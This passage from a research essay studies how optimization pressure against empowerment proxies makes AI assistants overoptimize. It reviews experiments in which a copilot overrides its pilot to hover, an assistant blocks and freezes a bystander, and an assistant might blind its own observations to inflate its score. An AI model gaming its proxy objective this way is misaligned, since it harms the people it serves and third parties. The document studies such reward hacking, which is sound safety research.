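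*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure on a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The policy proposed between 1 and 75 short action sequences, and a simulator scored each for safety and progress. The robot carried out the best one for five steps, then chose again. Khattar and colleagues put errors into the scoring simulator only, and rescored the chosen actions in a correct copy. Over 60 task cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with a perfect simulator and to 47.0% with a faulty one. More selection still helped on average, but in some groups it eventually did harm. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75.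 They picked out that group after seeing the results, but the fall also appeared when they ran more episodes.

The number of choices per episode matters as much as n. Choosing once among 16 plans applies 1.8 nats of pressure. Choosing among 16 plans at each of ten points in the episode can apply up to 18 nats, as much as a single choice among about 250 million plans. Khattar and colleagues' robot could choose up to 40 times per episode, so by the same formula, 75 candidates per choice can apply up to 133 nats. Two curves plotted against n may therefore reflect very different pressures at the same n.

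### One pool for every smaller n

If the assistant chooses only once, a single scored pool gives the whole best-of-n curve, as it does for chatbot answers. To calculate it, sort the pool's M plans from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The plan in position k wins a best-of-n draw when it is in the draw and the other n − 1 plans all come from the k − 1 below it. Its weight is therefore

w(k) = C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

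where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated gold score at n is the sum of the plans' gold scores times these weights. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind because it is cheaper and less noisy than drawing n plans again and again.

Suppose a pool has four plans with success rates of 20%, 60%, 90% and 40%, ordered from the lowest proxy score to the highest. At n = 1 each plan has a weight of 1/4, and the success rate is 52.5%. At n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 60%. At n = 3 they are 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4, which gives 52.5%. At n = 4 only the top plan counts, which gives 40%. Four plans are therefore enough to compute the whole curve, which peaks at n = 2.

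The top plan's weight is n/M, so the right-hand end of the curve, where n is large, depends on very few plans. A pool of 1,000 plans gives a fairly stable estimate at n = 50 but a poor one at n = 900, unless the experimenter averages over many layouts. Neighboring points on the curve also share the same plans, so their errors are correlated. Resampling whole layouts gives valid error bars.

The shortcut fails when the assistant chooses repeatedly, because each n then leads to different situations. Khattar and colleagues reused saved candidates to study single decisions. They took the decisions from episodes with 75 candidates and worked out which action a safety-first rule would have chosen from the first 5, 10, 30 or 50. The rule chose an unsafe action that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with all 75. This isolates the effect of selection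 at fixed states, but, as they point out, it does not show which states a robot following the rule would have reached.

### A KL budget for a whole episode

Best-of-n becomes expensive quickly, since each extra nat needs about 2.7 times as many plans. An experimenter can instead change the assistant's policy directly and measure how far it has moved. With the person's and the environment's probabilities canceling as described earlier, the KL divergence between the new and old distributions over episodes is

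KL = E[ Σ_t KL( π(· | h_t) ‖ π₀(· | h_t) ) ]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the base policy, h_t is everything the assistant has observed up to step t, and the average is over episodes under the new policy. The experimenter needs only the two policies' action probabilities along those episodes and doesn't need a model of the simulated human. But if the simulated human adapts to the assistant, the human's probabilities no longer cancel, and the formula leaves out part of the change.

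The same optimization pressure can produce very different assistants. A divergence of 0.1 nats per step over 50 steps adds up to 5 nats. If the base policy chooses evenly among five actions, the assistant can spread this divergence evenly and raise the probability of one favored action from 20% to about 40% at every step. Fully controlling one move takes log 5, or 1.61 nats, so the assistant could instead use the 5 nats to control three moves completely and leave the other 47 almost random.

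Researchers also report the quantity in different units. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the penalty for training chatbots as a discounted average over steps, which would be 0.1 in this example, where the total is 5. Each plot needs a label specifying the total or the average.

For a given budget, the best use of the KL divergence has a known form. Let q(x) be the probability that the base policy draws plan x and S(x) the plan's average proxy score. Among all distributions at the same KL divergence from q, the one with the highest expected score is

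p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(η · S(x))

This is called exponential tilting. At η = 0 it gives the base policy, and as η grows it approaches a policy that always chooses the top-scoring plan. Unlike n, η can take any value. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson sampling, which randomizes the number of candidates and closely approximates the tilted distribution without computing it.

Tilting also shows when more pressure stops helping. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, use the fact that the gold score rises with η exactly as long as the proxy and gold scores are positively correlated under the current tilted distribution. The peak is where that correlation reaches zero. Near the base policy, with d the square root of the KL divergence,

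gain in gold ≈ √2 · ρ · σ · d

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold over the base policy's plans and σ is the standard deviation of gold over them. If success rates vary between plans with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and ρ is 0.5, a divergence of 0.25 nats should gain about 7 points. An experimenter can estimate this slope from base-policy plans before applying any pressure, and compare it with the measured curve. In Bakshi and Bose's robot simulations, the predicted slope came within 6% of the measured one in 11 of 13 settings.

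Tilting whole episodes instead of plans would bring luck back in, because it would raise the probability of the person's convenient moves as well as the assistant's. In the earlier example, with η = 3 per bit, tilting episodes makes standing still about twice as likely as clearing the blocks. Tilting plans by their average score makes clearing the blocks 11 times as likely as standing still. For an assistant that reacts at every step, the correct version is

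π(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h) · exp(η · Q(h, a))

where Q(h, a) is the expected score still to come after action a, minus the KL divergence of later steps divided by η. The expectation covers whatever the person and chance do next, so the assistant gets no credit for good fortune.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

An assistant can stay close to the base policy at every step and still reach very different states. Suppose a lever locks a door permanently. The base policy pulls it with probability 0.1% at each step, and the optimized policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between the policies is only 0.04 nats per step, but after 50 steps the door is locked with probability 64% under the optimized policy, compared with 5% under the base policy. The KL divergence between their distributions of states at step 50 is 1.3 nats, about 30 times the per-step divergence.

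Laidlaw and colleagues found this in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy was close to it at each step, but over time it pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They then compared a KL penalty on actions with a KL penalty on visited states and actions, using the best-performing strength for each. The simulator's true score, in thousands (higher is better), was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after optimization without a penalty. The score was −73.4 with the penalty on actions, no better than the base policy, and −48.9 with the penalty on visited states and actions, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true score.

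The total divergence over the whole episode is less misleading than the average per step, because it is never smaller than the divergence between the state distributions at any given step. In the lever example, the total is 2.1 nats and the divergence between the state distributions is 1.3. But the total is only an upper bound, so an assistant that paces up and down in an unused corner can accumulate many nats without changing anything for the person.

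In a small gridworld, a program can calculate exactly how often each policy visits each arrangement of the person and the blocks, so recording both divergences takes little computation. In larger environments, the divergences have to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to tell which of the two policies a state came from, then calculated the divergence from its output. They tested divergence between visited states as a penalty, not as a measure of optimization pressure, so it isn't known whether it would make curves from different optimization methods line up better.

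### Planner strength

An assistant with a model of the environment can apply more pressure by increasing its search depth, the number of its own moves that it plans ahead. With five actions, there are 5 possible plans at depth 1, 125 at depth 3 and 15,625 at depth 6. The empowerment horizon has to stay the same as the depth rises because it is part of the proxy.

The number of simulations needs similar care. A planner with 1,000 simulations can test 100 plans ten times each, which applies more selection, or ten plans 100 times each, which gives more accurate scores. If the number of plans and the number of tests per plan increase together, optimization pressure and proxy accuracy both rise, and the curve does not show the effect of pressure alone.

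KL divergence from the base policy is nearly useless for comparing deterministic planners. If the base policy chooses uniformly among five actions, every such planner is about 80 nats away from it over 50 steps, whether it looks one move ahead or six. To compare these planners, the experimenter has to record the empowerment each one achieves.

Bakshi and Bose varied the strength of a planner. The planner drew 256 noisy variations on the plan of a policy cloned from demonstrations, scored them with a reward model, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. The weights were proportional to exp(score/λ), so lowering λ strengthened the optimization by putting more weight on the highest-scoring plans. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, with a reward model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, lowering λ from 3 to 0.01 cut the true return from 707 to 504. The cloned policy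 alone had a true return of 898.

They also ran the planner with the true reward in place of the learned one. On the drawer it scored 1,090, so the loss came from the reward model. But on a simulated one-legged hopper, harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls. An experiment on empowerment needs the same control, a planner that is given the person's goal and optimizes progress toward it. If the person's success still falls under harder search, the planner is causing the decline, and the decline is not evidence about empowerment.

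For soft maximization, Heitzig and Potham make the probability of an action proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power that the action leads to, in bits, and β is the inverse temperature. An action that is one bit better is twice as likely at β = 1 and 32 times as likely at β = 5. This is exponential tilting of a uniformly random policy, so the pressure can also be measured as the KL divergence from that policy. With four actions, one of them one bit better than the rest, the divergence is 0.05 nats at β = 1 and 1.0 at β = 5. If the best action is only a tenth of a bit better, β = 5 gives 0.01 nats. The same β therefore applies very different pressure in different environments, and a plot against β alone would be hard to compare with other results.

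In the learning experiment from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door. Heitzig and Potham raised β from 1 to 5 during training and stopped at 5 "to avoid over-optimization". In all five runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Heitzig and Potham report no other final value of β, so the result doesn't show whether there is a peak or, if there is, whether 5 is below it. Repeating the experiment with final values from 0 to 100 would be an easy first test.

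In reinforcement learning, more training steps apply more optimization pressure. Training should start from the base policy, since a network trained from scratch spends its first steps learning to move. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so saving the policy at regular intervals of KL divergence, instead of every thousand steps, would spread the points more evenly along the curve.

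### The closest precedent in small decision problems

The experiment by Karwowski and colleagues is the closest to the gridworld experiment proposed here, although it involves no person. They built small environments, including grids of up to 14 × 14 cells, randomly generated problems with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each, they drew a true reward at random, along with ten proxies at increasing distances from it.

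"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" varied the optimization pressure in two ways. One gave the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to α times the entropy of its action choice. The other had the agent choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the value of the action under the proxy. The paper plots its results against e^(−α), which is 0 for a uniformly random policy and 1 for one that fully optimizes the proxy. The two methods gave similar results.

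The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, but this counts falls of any size, and small falls were much more common than large ones. Falls tended to be larger, and peaks earlier, when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of states had no significant effect. Agents that cared less about the future had smaller falls, which goes against Cannell's expectation that long horizons make empowerment safer. But this is weak evidence about empowerment, because the effect was tiny and the rewards were random.

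Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Optimizing the proxy moves the policy along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it. The part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face may point away from the true reward's direction, in which case raising the proxy further lowers the true reward.

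A two-dimensional example shows how this could happen to an assistant. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how thoroughly it clears the person's way, and let y, between 0 and 2, be how much it keeps them out of dead ends. Suppose that estimated empowerment is 3x + y and that the person's success, on some scale, is 3x − y, because some people want to be in dead ends. If the assistant starts at x = y = 0 and follows the steepest increase in estimated empowerment, x rises three units for each unit of y. Success climbs to 2.67, when x reaches its maximum. The assistant can then raise estimated empowerment only by blocking more dead ends, which lowers success. By y = 2, estimated empowerment has risen from 3.33 to 5 and success has fallen from 2.67 to 1.

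Whether the geometric argument applies depends on the proxy. It applies to the exact empowerment of a state, computed on the assumption that the assistant then stands still, because with a fixed simulated human this is an ordinary reward. The person's goal is hidden, and the assistant can learn about it from their earlier moves, so the coordinates have to be frequencies of whole observation histories. The argument doesn't apply to effective empowerment. Because effective empowerment depends on how the person and the assistant behave together, its direction changes as the assistant's policy changes, and the path could bend before it reaches any face.

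### The weight on an empowerment bonus

Another apparent way to raise the pressure is to train an assistant on a task reward plus c times the person's empowerment and then increase c. Du and colleagues did this in Lunar Lander. This helps determine how large the bonus should be, but increasing c also changes how much task reward the assistant will give up for empowerment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of optimization pressure.

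Suppose that one plan earns a task reward of 1 and gives the person 2 bits of empowerment, and another earns 0.5 and gives 4 bits. An assistant that always finds the better plan by its own objective chooses the first when c is below 0.25 and the second when c is above 0.25. Task performance halves when c crosses that value because empowerment gets more weight, even though the empowerment values are exact and the assistant optimizes equally hard throughout.

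The zero point is also wrong, because at c = 0 the assistant has already been fully trained on the task reward and may be overoptimizing it, whereas the curve should start at the base policy. The simplest solution is to drop the task reward. If the application needs both rewards, the experimenter can fix c, treat the weighted sum as the proxy and vary n or the KL budget. Repeating this for a few values of c gives a family of curves that show how c changes the amount of optimization at which the peak occurs.

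### The choice of base policy

The base policy defines zero optimization pressure. An assistant that always stands still doesn't work for this, even though it corresponds to no help. Best-of-n would draw n copies of the same idle plan, and any policy that moves would have infinite KL divergence from the base policy.

A random policy, which Karwowski and colleagues used, fixes this. But randomly pushing blocks can do harm, so part of the early gain would come from the assistant no longer doing that harm. A random policy is also very far in KL divergence from one that mostly stands still. An assistant that makes three useful pushes and then stands still for 47 steps is 80 nats from a policy that chooses evenly among standing still and four moves, but 16 nats from a policy that stands still 90% of the time and otherwise moves at random. KL divergence thus gives the same behavior very different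 optimization pressures depending on the base policy, so it can't be used to compare peaks measured from different base policies.

The third option is to imitate ordinary help, which is closest to what Gao and colleagues did when they started from a model trained on human-written answers. In Overcooked, the assistant can imitate recordings of human pairs. In the gridworld, the experimenter could record an assistant that knows the person's goal and then train a copy that can't see the goal. The copy may learn to guess goals from the person's movements. This is acceptable if the recordings contain no held-out goals, because the copy already has the ability at zero pressure.

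A competent base policy leaves less room for improvement. On Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, where the cloned policy was already near the optimum, a reward model trained on 500 comparisons reduced the true return from the weakest search onward. On their two walking robots, the true return first rose with distance from the base policy and then fell. So an experiment that starts from good ordinary help may find that the true return is highest at zero pressure, while the same proxy shows a clear peak at higher pressure when the starting policy is random. Both results would be valid, but the first is closer to the decision a developer faces.

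The policy also has to vary enough to offer real choices, but that variation lowers the average score. On the drawer task, copies of the cloned action with added noise averaged 755, against 898 for the clean action. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer only got back to 898, so all the apparent gain from selection came from removing noise that the experiment had added. The plot should therefore show two reference levels, one for a single draw from the noisy base policy and one for the base policy without noise.

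Laidlaw and colleagues count a score as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the states and actions that the base policy produces. Their guarantee covers only policies that stay within those states and actions. For empowerment, the experimenter can check the correlation between estimated empowerment and success before optimizing anything. Mixing a small share of random moves, perhaps 10%, into the imitation policy would help meet the second condition, because the imitation policy would then have some chance of doing anything the optimized assistant might do. With five possible moves, each choice would add at most 3.9 nats to the KL divergence from the imitation policy.

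My suggestion would be to use this mixture as the main base policy and repeat the experiment from a random one.

### Two axes for every method

As with reward models, experiments should plot the gold measure against the proxy score as well as against KL divergence. The proxy score should be what the assistant achieves in new episodes, not the score its plan had when it was selected. The two can move in opposite directions. In some of Bakshi and Bose's settings, including the drawer task with human labels, harder search lowered even the reward model's score for the episode the robot carried out. They interpret this as the planner choosing plans that looked good in advance but did not hold up once it planned again. True return also fell, but this isn't overoptimization in the sense used here, because the achieved proxy score wasn't rising.

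In a small grid, a program can compute exactly the most empowerment any assistant could achieve. The achieved score can then be rescaled so that zero is the average empowerment under the base policy and one is this maximum, which lets best-of-n, tilting, planning and reinforcement learning share one horizontal axis. Each method's points should be joined in order of increasing pressure, because the line will double back if the achieved score falls at high pressure.

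If the curves coincide on this axis but not against KL divergence, the harm depends on how much estimated empowerment the assistant has gained, and the method affects only how quickly it gets there. If the curves differ even on this axis, the methods are finding different kinds of high-scoring behavior, and a peak measured with best-of-n would be a poor guide to an assistant trained by reinforcement learning. Bakshi and Bose have partial evidence on a related question. Within each task, the results for all their temperatures fell near one curve in the square root of the KL divergence. A curve fitted to one weighting rule predicted another rule's results only roughly, with errors of 16% to 57% of the spread in those results. Both rules belong to the same planner, so a planner and a trained policy could easily agree less well.

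## Existing results in which more empowerment meant less help

The clearest published sign that performance peaks at an intermediate weight on empowerment is from a Lunar Lander copilot. Du and colleagues trained it on the game's own reward plus a weight, c, times the variance-based estimate of empowerment. When they tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, 0.001 worked best. Larger weights generally made the copilot concentrate on keeping the lander steady, and if the weight was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

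This looks like overoptimization, but Du and colleagues published landing rates for only two weights, 0 and 0.001, and described the effect of larger ones in words, so the results don't form a curve. A best value inside the tested range is also weak evidence on its own. If the weight made no difference and they had tested seven values, one per power of ten, the best would still fall between the lowest and highest by chance five times out of seven. The hovering is better evidence because it is a specific failure that occurs at high weights and has an obvious cause.

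Most of the remaining evidence consists of endpoints, meaning results for a finished assistant, usually next to those for a random one.

### Why the copilot hovered

A lander in the air can end up in many positions, but one that has landed can't go anywhere because the game is over. Landing is therefore like the dead end in the gridworld, a goal that takes away the person's options. Exact empowerment would also be higher when hovering than after landing, so the cause is probably objective mismatch more than estimator error.

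The sweep is still poor evidence about optimization pressure because raising c changes the copilot's objective. The best weight also depends on the units, so the figure of 0.001 has no meaning outside this setup. If the program measured positions in units a tenth as large, every variance would be 100 times as large, and the same copilot would need a weight of 0.00001.

At the best weight, the bonus mostly helped. Du and colleagues trained copilots with four imperfect simulated pilots, with and without the bonus, and then tested every copilot with every pilot. The table gives the percentage of successful landings for each pilot, alone and with its best copilot:

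| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the controls | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The noisy pilot gained the most, and did slightly worse with an ordinary copilot than alone. The pilot in the top row issues no commands, so the bonus can't have helped by giving it more control, yet landings rose from 5.9% to 9.7%. Some of the benefit must come from the copilot flying more steadily.

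In the study with 20 people, participants landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot (SD 9 percentage points) and 33% with the one trained on the bonus (SD 7 percentage points; p < 0.0001). Both copilots had first practiced for 500 episodes with the laggy pilot, the only simulated pilot that the bonus didn't help, so the result with that pilot was a poor predictor of the result with people. Du and colleagues give no landing rate for people flying alone, so the study shows that the bonus improved the copilot, but not how much either copilot helped.

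Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier when it had the bonus (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale), and this difference remained significant after a correction for asking several questions. They also rated their own control higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after the correction. Their comments suggest that, even at the best weight, the copilot with the bonus increased stability partly by reducing their control over the sideways thrusters, though most could work with this.

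### A cruder proxy in the gridworld

In their gridworld, Du and colleagues changed the proxy instead of the weight. With the simulated human trapped in a corner, an assistant that counted distinct outcomes succeeded in all 100 trials, and the human took 5.24 steps on average. When the assistant used the variance instead, it succeeded in 99 trials, and the human took 8.79 steps on average. They explain that the variance is a less accurate proxy and occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

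One failed trial in 100 is very little evidence. An assistant with a true success rate of 99% would have no failures in 100 trials 37% of the time. The delay is more convincing because trips were 68% longer, and they were also longer when the human started in the center. In a world without noise, the count is close to exact empowerment, so most of the delay is probably due to estimator error.

The crude proxy was still useful. With the human in the corner, an assistant that inferred the goal succeeded 90% of the time when it considered every cell as a possible goal, and 92% when it considered only two cells, neither of which was the true goal. With the human in the center, the assistant that considered two wrong cells succeeded 55% of the time, while the variance-based assistant succeeded every time. These results are endpoints for two proxies, so they don't show what would happen if the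 assistant optimized either one harder.

### Worse than a random assistant

Stronger evidence of harm comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which compares the contrastive method ESR with the variance-based method in Overcooked. The simulated human was a network trained to copy people's play. The comparison also included an assistant that moved at random and one that inferred the person's reward from their behavior. The average scores were:

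| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Variance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In Cramped Room, the variance-based assistant scored 93% less than the random one. If the scores use the game's usual 20 points per soup, the pair served about one soup every four games, compared with three or four per game with the random assistant. The variance-based assistant scored 38% less in Asymmetric Advantages, and the two were too close to tell apart in Coordination Ring. Myers and colleagues write that the variance-based assistant did no better than a random controller, which understates how badly it did in two of the three kitchens.

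An assistant normally starts training by acting roughly at random, so one that ends at 5.13 where random moves score 69.26 probably got much worse during training. But the final score can't show whether performance rose before it fell. This matters to a developer because stopping early would help if performance rose first. If it fell from the start, any optimization does harm, and the only remedy is another proxy.

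The assistant that inferred rewards, rather than maximizing empowerment, also scored well below the random one in Cramped Room, at 39.24. Training on the wrong objective may therefore be especially harmful in a small kitchen where the cooks easily collide. A score for the person working alone would help interpret these results, because a randomly moving partner may help or hinder.

ESR beat the random assistant in all three layouts, by 21% to 40%, which suggests that the problem was the variance formula, not the aim of empowering the person. Myers and colleagues expected this, arguing that scores based on random rollouts don't scale to complex environments. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the clone always wants onion soup, and ESR can learn that goal from the clone's behavior while the variance-based score can't.

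The gridworld results point the same way. With two blocks, ESR and the variance-based assistant reached similar rewards, and ESR learned more slowly. With 5, 7 and 10 blocks, ESR did much better, and the variance-based assistant did worse than a random one. Myers and colleagues plot reward against training time, averaged over 20 runs, but they don't plot the variance score, so readers can't check whether it was still rising while the reward was low. The assistant may have maximized the variance score well when the score was a poor proxy, or it may have failed to learn to maximize anything.

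Myers and colleagues also compared ESR with two altered versions. The first removed the assistant's own action from the estimator's inputs. Performance dropped, especially with many blocks, so the quality of the estimate seems to matter more as the environment gets harder. The second made the assistant greedy, so it chose whichever action was most empowering at that moment and ignored later empowerment. It did far worse than the normal version, which discounted later empowerment by a factor of 0.9 per step. The greedy assistant presumably also achieved less empowerment over the whole episode. If so, the greedy and normal versions are two points on the rising side of a curve, where more optimization means more help.

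Myers and colleagues also mention a way ESR could go wrong that their experiments don't test. ESR assumes the person and the assistant see the same state. An assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping, for instance by looking only at the places the person's actions affect.

### Cases in which the empowerment objective helped

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, by contrast, the robot described earlier unlocked the door for the person in all five runs, but in that grid the empowering action and the helpful action were the same.

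Ellis and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a coding assistant they trained to write only predictable text. They paired it with a language model playing the programmer, gave the pair 554 competition problems, and measured how many of the finished programs passed every test. With Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and Gemma 3 27B as the programmer, 17.6% passed, compared with 7.0% for the best of the other assistants. With a stronger programmer, Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. With Qwen3 8B as the assistant and the stronger programmer, they were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference of only about one standard error.

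These comparisons are all between assistants, so they don't show how often the simulated programmer would succeed alone. They also don't show how performance changes with the threshold that decides how much text counts as predictable, because Ellis and colleagues report simulation results for only one value. For the study with people they used a much higher threshold, which a pilot study had favored, but they don't report the pilot scores for the other thresholds.

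A sweep of the threshold would be informative. At one extreme the assistant suggests nothing, and at the other it writes the whole program and leaves the person no decisions, so the best value is probably somewhere in between. But as with the lander's weight, changing the threshold changes the objective, so finding a best value wouldn't show that help peaks as optimization pressure increases.

In the human study, 18 participants worked on the same problem first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment-trained assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text), and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared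 with 333.

The simulations show that acceptance is a doubtful gold measure. With Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the stronger simulated programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained version limited to 10 tokens and 32% from the empowerment-trained version. Yet its programs passed 16% of the time with the untrained version and 28% with the trained one. Short, harmless suggestions are easy to accept. Ellis and colleagues recognize the problem and propose a measure that counts only correct programs and subtracts for the text a person has to read and write. They did not apply it to the human participants, so the study is evidence that people liked the assistant, but only indirect evidence that it helped them solve problems.

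### Help for one person at another's expense

An assistant can also help its user while harming someone else, which a gold measure based only on the user's success would miss. *When Empowerment Disempowers* tests for this in grids with two simulated people: a user, whose empowerment the assistant maximizes, and a bystander, who also has a goal to reach. The two don't compete, since both can stand on the same goal cell and each earns a separate reward.

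In one grid, the user starts trapped in a corner. To free the user, the assistant pushes a box to the right, which blocks the hallway the bystander needs. Yang and colleagues note that the user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could also pull the box back afterward, but it never does, because its objective doesn't reward this.

Yang and colleagues then changed what the assistant could do. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much as before. One that could move any box from a distance also harmed the bystander. In the last grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more and more as training went on. This is probably because the user and the bystander can't pass through each other, so a moving bystander can get in the user's way.

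Bad estimates of the user's empowerment are unlikely to explain the harm to the bystander. Yang and colleagues tested four scores (sampled information, variance, the number of reachable states and the entropy of future states), and all four led to the same harm in every grid. Even a perfect estimate would leave out the bystander, so this is a case of objective mismatch.

These experiments come closer in form to an overoptimization curve than anything else in this literature. Yang and colleagues plot estimated empowerment and reward for both the user and a bystander over the course of training, averaged over five runs, with a random assistant for reference. They score empowerment with simulated rollouts, and the scoring doesn't change as the assistant learns, so longer training applies more pressure to a fixed proxy. In the hallway grid, the user ended up with more reward than with a random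 assistant, so any late decline was too small to cancel the gain. The bystander's reward fell. Whether the experiment shows overoptimization therefore depends on whose success counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's success rises steadily from 10% to 80% while the bystander's falls from 90% to 10%. The average for the two people then drops from 50% to 45%, even though the user's curve only rises.

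To see how common the harm is, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the key and the goal. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them (96%). The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block the way with the box. The result is narrow because all 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so in effect they test one hallway many times. The criterion is also lenient. It counts any drop, however small, in the bystander's empowerment between the first five and last five rounds of training, as long as the user's empowerment rose.

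Yang and colleagues also designed the layouts by hand, because the harm requires a bottleneck, here a narrow hallway that only one person or assistant can pass through at a time. They started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible, although they note that the harm can occur without this. The 96% therefore comes from a layout chosen to show the harm, and is little evidence of how common the harm would be elsewhere.

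One possible remedy is to maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham criticize channel capacity for offering no way to combine several people's empowerment, and they intend their own measure to provide one. Yang and colleagues tried the simple sum in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander's empowerment increased in about half of them and was statistically indistinguishable from its level with a random assistant in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's reward was significantly lower than with an assistant that served only the user. In the original hallway grid, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

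## What could set where the peak falls

Suppose an assistant samples three kinds of plan from its base policy. It can do nothing, clear a path for the person, or exploit a flaw in the empowerment estimator that makes the person look far more empowered than they are.

| Plan | Chance per draw | Estimated empowerment | Person's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 69% | lowest | 60% |
| Clear a path | 30% | middle | 90% |
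| Exploit | 1% | highest | 10% |

The assistant draws n plans and keeps the one with the highest estimate. It stays idle only if every draw is idle, which has probability 0.69^n, and it avoids the exploit only if no draw contains it, which has probability 0.99^n. The person's expected success is therefore

S(n) = 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.99^n − 0.3 · 0.69^n

This gives 68.5% at n = 1, a peak of 82.3% at n = 7, and 39% at n = 100. Going from n draws to n + 1 adds 0.093 · 0.69^n by replacing an idle plan and subtracts 0.008 · 0.99^n by letting in an exploit. The gain shrinks by almost a third with each draw, while the loss hardly changes. The loss from one more draw is about 0.75 points at both n = 6 and n = 7, but the gain falls from 1.0 points to 0.69.

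If the exploit is ten times rarer (0.1%, with idle at 69.9%), the peak moves only to n = 14, with a success rate of 88.7%. At 0.01% it moves to n = 20. The gain from an extra draw shrinks tenfold every six or seven draws, so each tenfold cut in the exploit's frequency delays the peak by about that many. The point where selection becomes worse than no selection moves much further, from n = 32 to n = 306 when the exploit's frequency falls to 0.1%. Reports of a measured curve should give both numbers, because a large improvement in the estimator can barely move the peak and still make the assistant much safer at larger n. When an estimator's errors are heavy-tailed, increasing n keeps turning up rarer plans with even larger errors.

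The exact KL divergence at n = 7 is about 0.87 nats. The usual formula gives 1.09, which is too high because all plans of one kind tie. Beirami and colleagues described this kind of overestimate. With the rarer exploit, the peak is at 1.16 nats.

Khalaf and colleagues give a general equation for the best-of-n peak. With Q(u) defined as before, the peak is the n that solves

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

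with u running from 0 to 1. In this example the solution is n = 7.3. They also built a proxy that matched the gold score except among its top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold score. Even when this affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a well-tuned softer selection rule beat plain best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50. Khattar and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their robot at 75 candidates. When the scoring simulator had faulty dynamics, choosing by a weighted lottery instead of always taking the top score raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% with one fault and from 48.7% to 53.0% with another. Each gain is only about one and a half standard errors, and they are the best of four lottery settings.

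In the example, the peak's position depends on how quickly selection finds helpful plans and how often the base policy draws harmful plans that score even higher. The table lists seven factors that could change one or both. All are hypotheses, since nobody has measured these effects for an assistant that maximizes empowerment.

| Change | Main hypothesis | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimator | Later, higher peak | Earlier, lower peak, if empowerment itself misleads |
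| Longer empowerment horizon | Highest peak when the horizon matches the length of the person's trips | Higher peak and smaller fall throughout |
| More concentrated goals | Earlier, lower peak | No peak, if the goals are in well-connected places |
| More competent person | Shallower fall | Peak at n = 1, because the person needs no help |
| More actions for the assistant | Earlier peak | Later peak, because there are more harmless ways to help |
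| Bottlenecks and irreversible moves | Earlier peak, steeper fall | Higher peak, because help is worth more |
| Better base policy | Higher peak after fewer draws | Peak at about the same KL divergence |

### Estimator quality

More rollouts, or more recorded experience for the contrastive method ESR, should make exploits rarer. The peak should then come later and be higher, as it did with larger reward models. The improvement may be slow if it follows the square-root-of-a-logarithm growth that Aouad and colleagues found for reward models.

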